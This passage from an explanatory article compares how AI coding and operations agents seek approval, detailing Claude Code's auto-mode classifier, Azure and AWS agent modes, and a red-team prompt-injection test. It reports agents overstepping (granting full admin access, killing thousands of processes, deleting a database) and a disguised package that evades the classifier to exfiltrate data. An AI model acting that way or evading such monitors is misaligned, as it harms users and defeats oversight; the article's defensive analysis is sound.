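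GitHub Copilot's coding agent submits its work as a pull request, so a developer reviews the finished change instead of each command. Teams can combine this review with fewer permission prompts while the agent works. Anthropic reports that Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run Claude Code in auto mode and have engineers review its pull requests. Nuro's agents work overnight, when nobody is available to answer prompts.

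### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, some of Claude Code's actions skip the classifier. It can read and search files and run commands that the user has specifically allowed. It can also edit files inside the project, since the developer can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

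The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions from Anthropic to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again and reasons through the decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real oversteps. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed oversteps to 17%. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

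More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, using credentials or code that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier then considers whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete shared copies of code, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

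Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. This prevents the agent's explanations from misleading the classifier about whether a command is safe. It also keeps out prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file. When the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

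When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

Anthropic gives examples from its own offices. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another session, it tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of programs, which would have disrupted other people's work. The classifier stopped both actions. A tired reviewer could easily have missed the billing error, because a command that grants access looks much the same whichever role it names.

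Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no classifier, so nearly all of Claude Code's advantage came from the models, and the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. Auto-review seems to have made a larger difference to Codex, and OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

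The classifier can also miss an attack because the command alone doesn't show everything it will do. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a second package before running the tests. The second package secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. The command to run it looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could reliably stop the attack.

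### The checkout under three designs

The table compares the designs by who gives the final go-ahead, who carries out the step and what the check covers.

| Design | Who decides | Who acts | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana Assistant investigation | A person | A person | The findings, with the queries and evidence |
| AWS Ops Agent, directed actions | A person | The agent | Each change and its target |
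| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | An administrator | The agent | Changes to infrastructure, but not emails or messages |
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | The agent | The agent | Fixed limits beforehand and the result afterwards |
| Datadog Bits | The agent or a person, depending on the team's rules | The agent | The kind of action and where it would take effect |
| Claude Code, manual approval | The user | The agent | Each command or edit |
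| Claude Code, auto mode | The agent, unless the classifier blocks it | The agent | Most commands, compared with fixed rules and the user's request |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | A developer | The agent, on a copy of the code | The finished pull request |

Suppose the shop uses AWS's agent when the checkout fails at 3 a.m. The agent attributes the failure to the release and proposes a rollback, with steps for undoing it. The engineer wakes up, reads the evidence and approves the rollback. The ten-minute review costs the usual $5,050. The steps for undoing the rollback would not repair any mishandled orders. If the shop never turned on directed actions, the engineer also has to run the command.

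*Run Modes*, a page from a demonstration of Azure SRE Agent, shows a checkout that fails because of a deliberately wrong setting. In Review mode the agent proposes to correct the setting, and in Autonomous mode it corrects the setting and reports that the checkout works again. Only an administrator of the agent can approve a repair in Review mode. If the engineer on call isn't an administrator and needs 20 minutes to reach one, the shop loses another $10,000 in sales, more than the $8,000 that approval saved on average in the earlier example. A shop that uses Review mode should therefore make everyone on its on-call rota an administrator.

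Whether Claude Code acts in auto mode depends largely on how the engineer words the request. Changes to the live checkout are blocked by default, and Anthropic's rules treat "can we fix this?" as a question, so the classifier should block the agent from making one. If the engineer types "roll the checkout back to the previous version", the command matches the request and will probably go ahead. But the classifier isn't given the logs, because they reach the agent as tool results, so it has no evidence about whether the release caused the failure. If the card payment company is at fault, the classifier will let the useless rollback through. That is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

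### Autonomous for some actions only

In Azure's Review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to infrastructure. It can send emails and post messages without approval, guided by the instructions in the team's response plan. Engineers who choose this mode because they want the agent's intelligence without its autonomy might assume that it will ask before it does anything. But the agent might wait for permission to restart a server, which takes a minute and does little harm, while it emails the whole company that the new release broke the checkout. The team can't recall that email if the diagnosis is wrong.

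Autonomous mode can be similarly misleading because, according to Microsoft, the agent must ask a person for temporary access in any mode if it lacks permission for a change.

Teams can set finer rules for individual tools. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* divides these rules into "allow", "ask" and "deny". An "ask" rule may not work as its writer expects, because its effect depends on the run mode. If an administrator at the shop adds an "ask" rule for database changes, the agent asks for approval in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the software approves the changes automatically. The rule therefore has no effect in the mode where the shop most needs it. To make the agent ask in both modes, the administrator has to write a "hook", a separate check that takes priority over the run mode.

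"Allow" rules can also undermine the restriction on who may approve. Any user can add one for a single conversation, and the tool then runs immediately, even in Review mode. Microsoft suggests this as a temporary override for an on-call engineer. The shop would no longer need to find an administrator at 3 a.m., but a user who isn't permitted to approve restarts could allow all of them in that conversation. An administrator can prevent this for particularly dangerous commands by denying them, since an "allow" rule can't override a "deny".

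The word "autonomous" doesn't convey any of this. An engineer will learn more by listing the actions the shop's agent can currently take without involving a person than by asking whether it is autonomous.

### Who chooses the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Its main justification was the experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud platforms still had to turn auto mode on, although Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the next week, on the same three plans. The safety data it had published covered only Claude Code, so they support the October change less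 strongly.

Users who had already chosen a default kept it, though some received a one-time invitation to switch. The change therefore mainly affects people who never chose. More sessions will now run in auto mode whether or not anybody trusts the agent more, and a researcher who treated the increase as growing trust would be measuring Anthropic's decision. (Claude Code's users did already approve more actions automatically as they gained experience.)

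Auto mode means more checking for some users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. A developer who considered manual approval more cautious may therefore have had less protection under it than under auto mode. The rules also show that people will work around a cautious default if they find it annoying enough.

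Microsoft's defaults are confusing. The company recommends Review mode for production incidents, and new agents start in that mode, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. A plan's mode overrides the agent's general setting. A team could read that Review is the default, create a plan without changing its mode, and discover during its first incident that the agent acts without asking for approval. The agent would still need permission to change the system, but a team that expected to approve each repair may well have granted it.

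AWS's agent cannot change anything until the customer registers a role and then turns on the agent's actions. Leaving actions off by default seems better for live systems, because a team that has never opened the settings has probably not tested the agent either.

Microsoft suggests that teams watch the agent's recommendations in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they always approve. That is too short for an ordinary team. A team with five incidents a week would see 10 in two weeks or 20 in four. Even if the agent got every one right, the team could rule out only error rates above about 26% after 10 incidents or 14% after 20. The team should also check afterwards whether each approved repair was correct, because a team can approve a wrong one.

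### Proofs and stop buttons

AWS is also trying to replace approval with mathematical proof. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that the company released a preview of a service called Greenlight on December 1. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service verifies that the agents will stay within them using automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that uses logic to prove or disprove statements. Unlike a test, which shows how an agent behaved in one situation, a proof can cover every situation the rule describes. AWS has used the technique on its own cloud infrastructure for more than a decade.

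At the shop, a proof could establish that the agent will never delete an order, which no realistic track record could do. But somebody has to think of that rule first, and an agent that is allowed to roll back releases can still do so by mistake. The engineers would still need to find out how often it identifies the wrong release as the cause of a problem.

In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had proposed a different safeguard, in which an authorised person can always stop an advanced model in the middle of a task. He argued that companies should treat such models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. With this safeguard, an agent could still act without waiting for approval.

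Like a veto, a stop button helps only if somebody is watching. The damage must also develop slowly enough for that person to react. Nobody could have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. If the shop's agent deletes abandoned baskets from 1% of customers at a time and pauses after each batch, an engineer who notices missing orders can stop it before it does most of the damage.

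Stopping can also create a new problem. If an engineer halts a rollback when five of the shop's ten servers have returned to the old version, customers' orders will pass through two versions that may record them differently. The engineers would need to decide beforehand whether pressing the button should make the agent finish the rollback, reverse it or take the five changed servers out of use.
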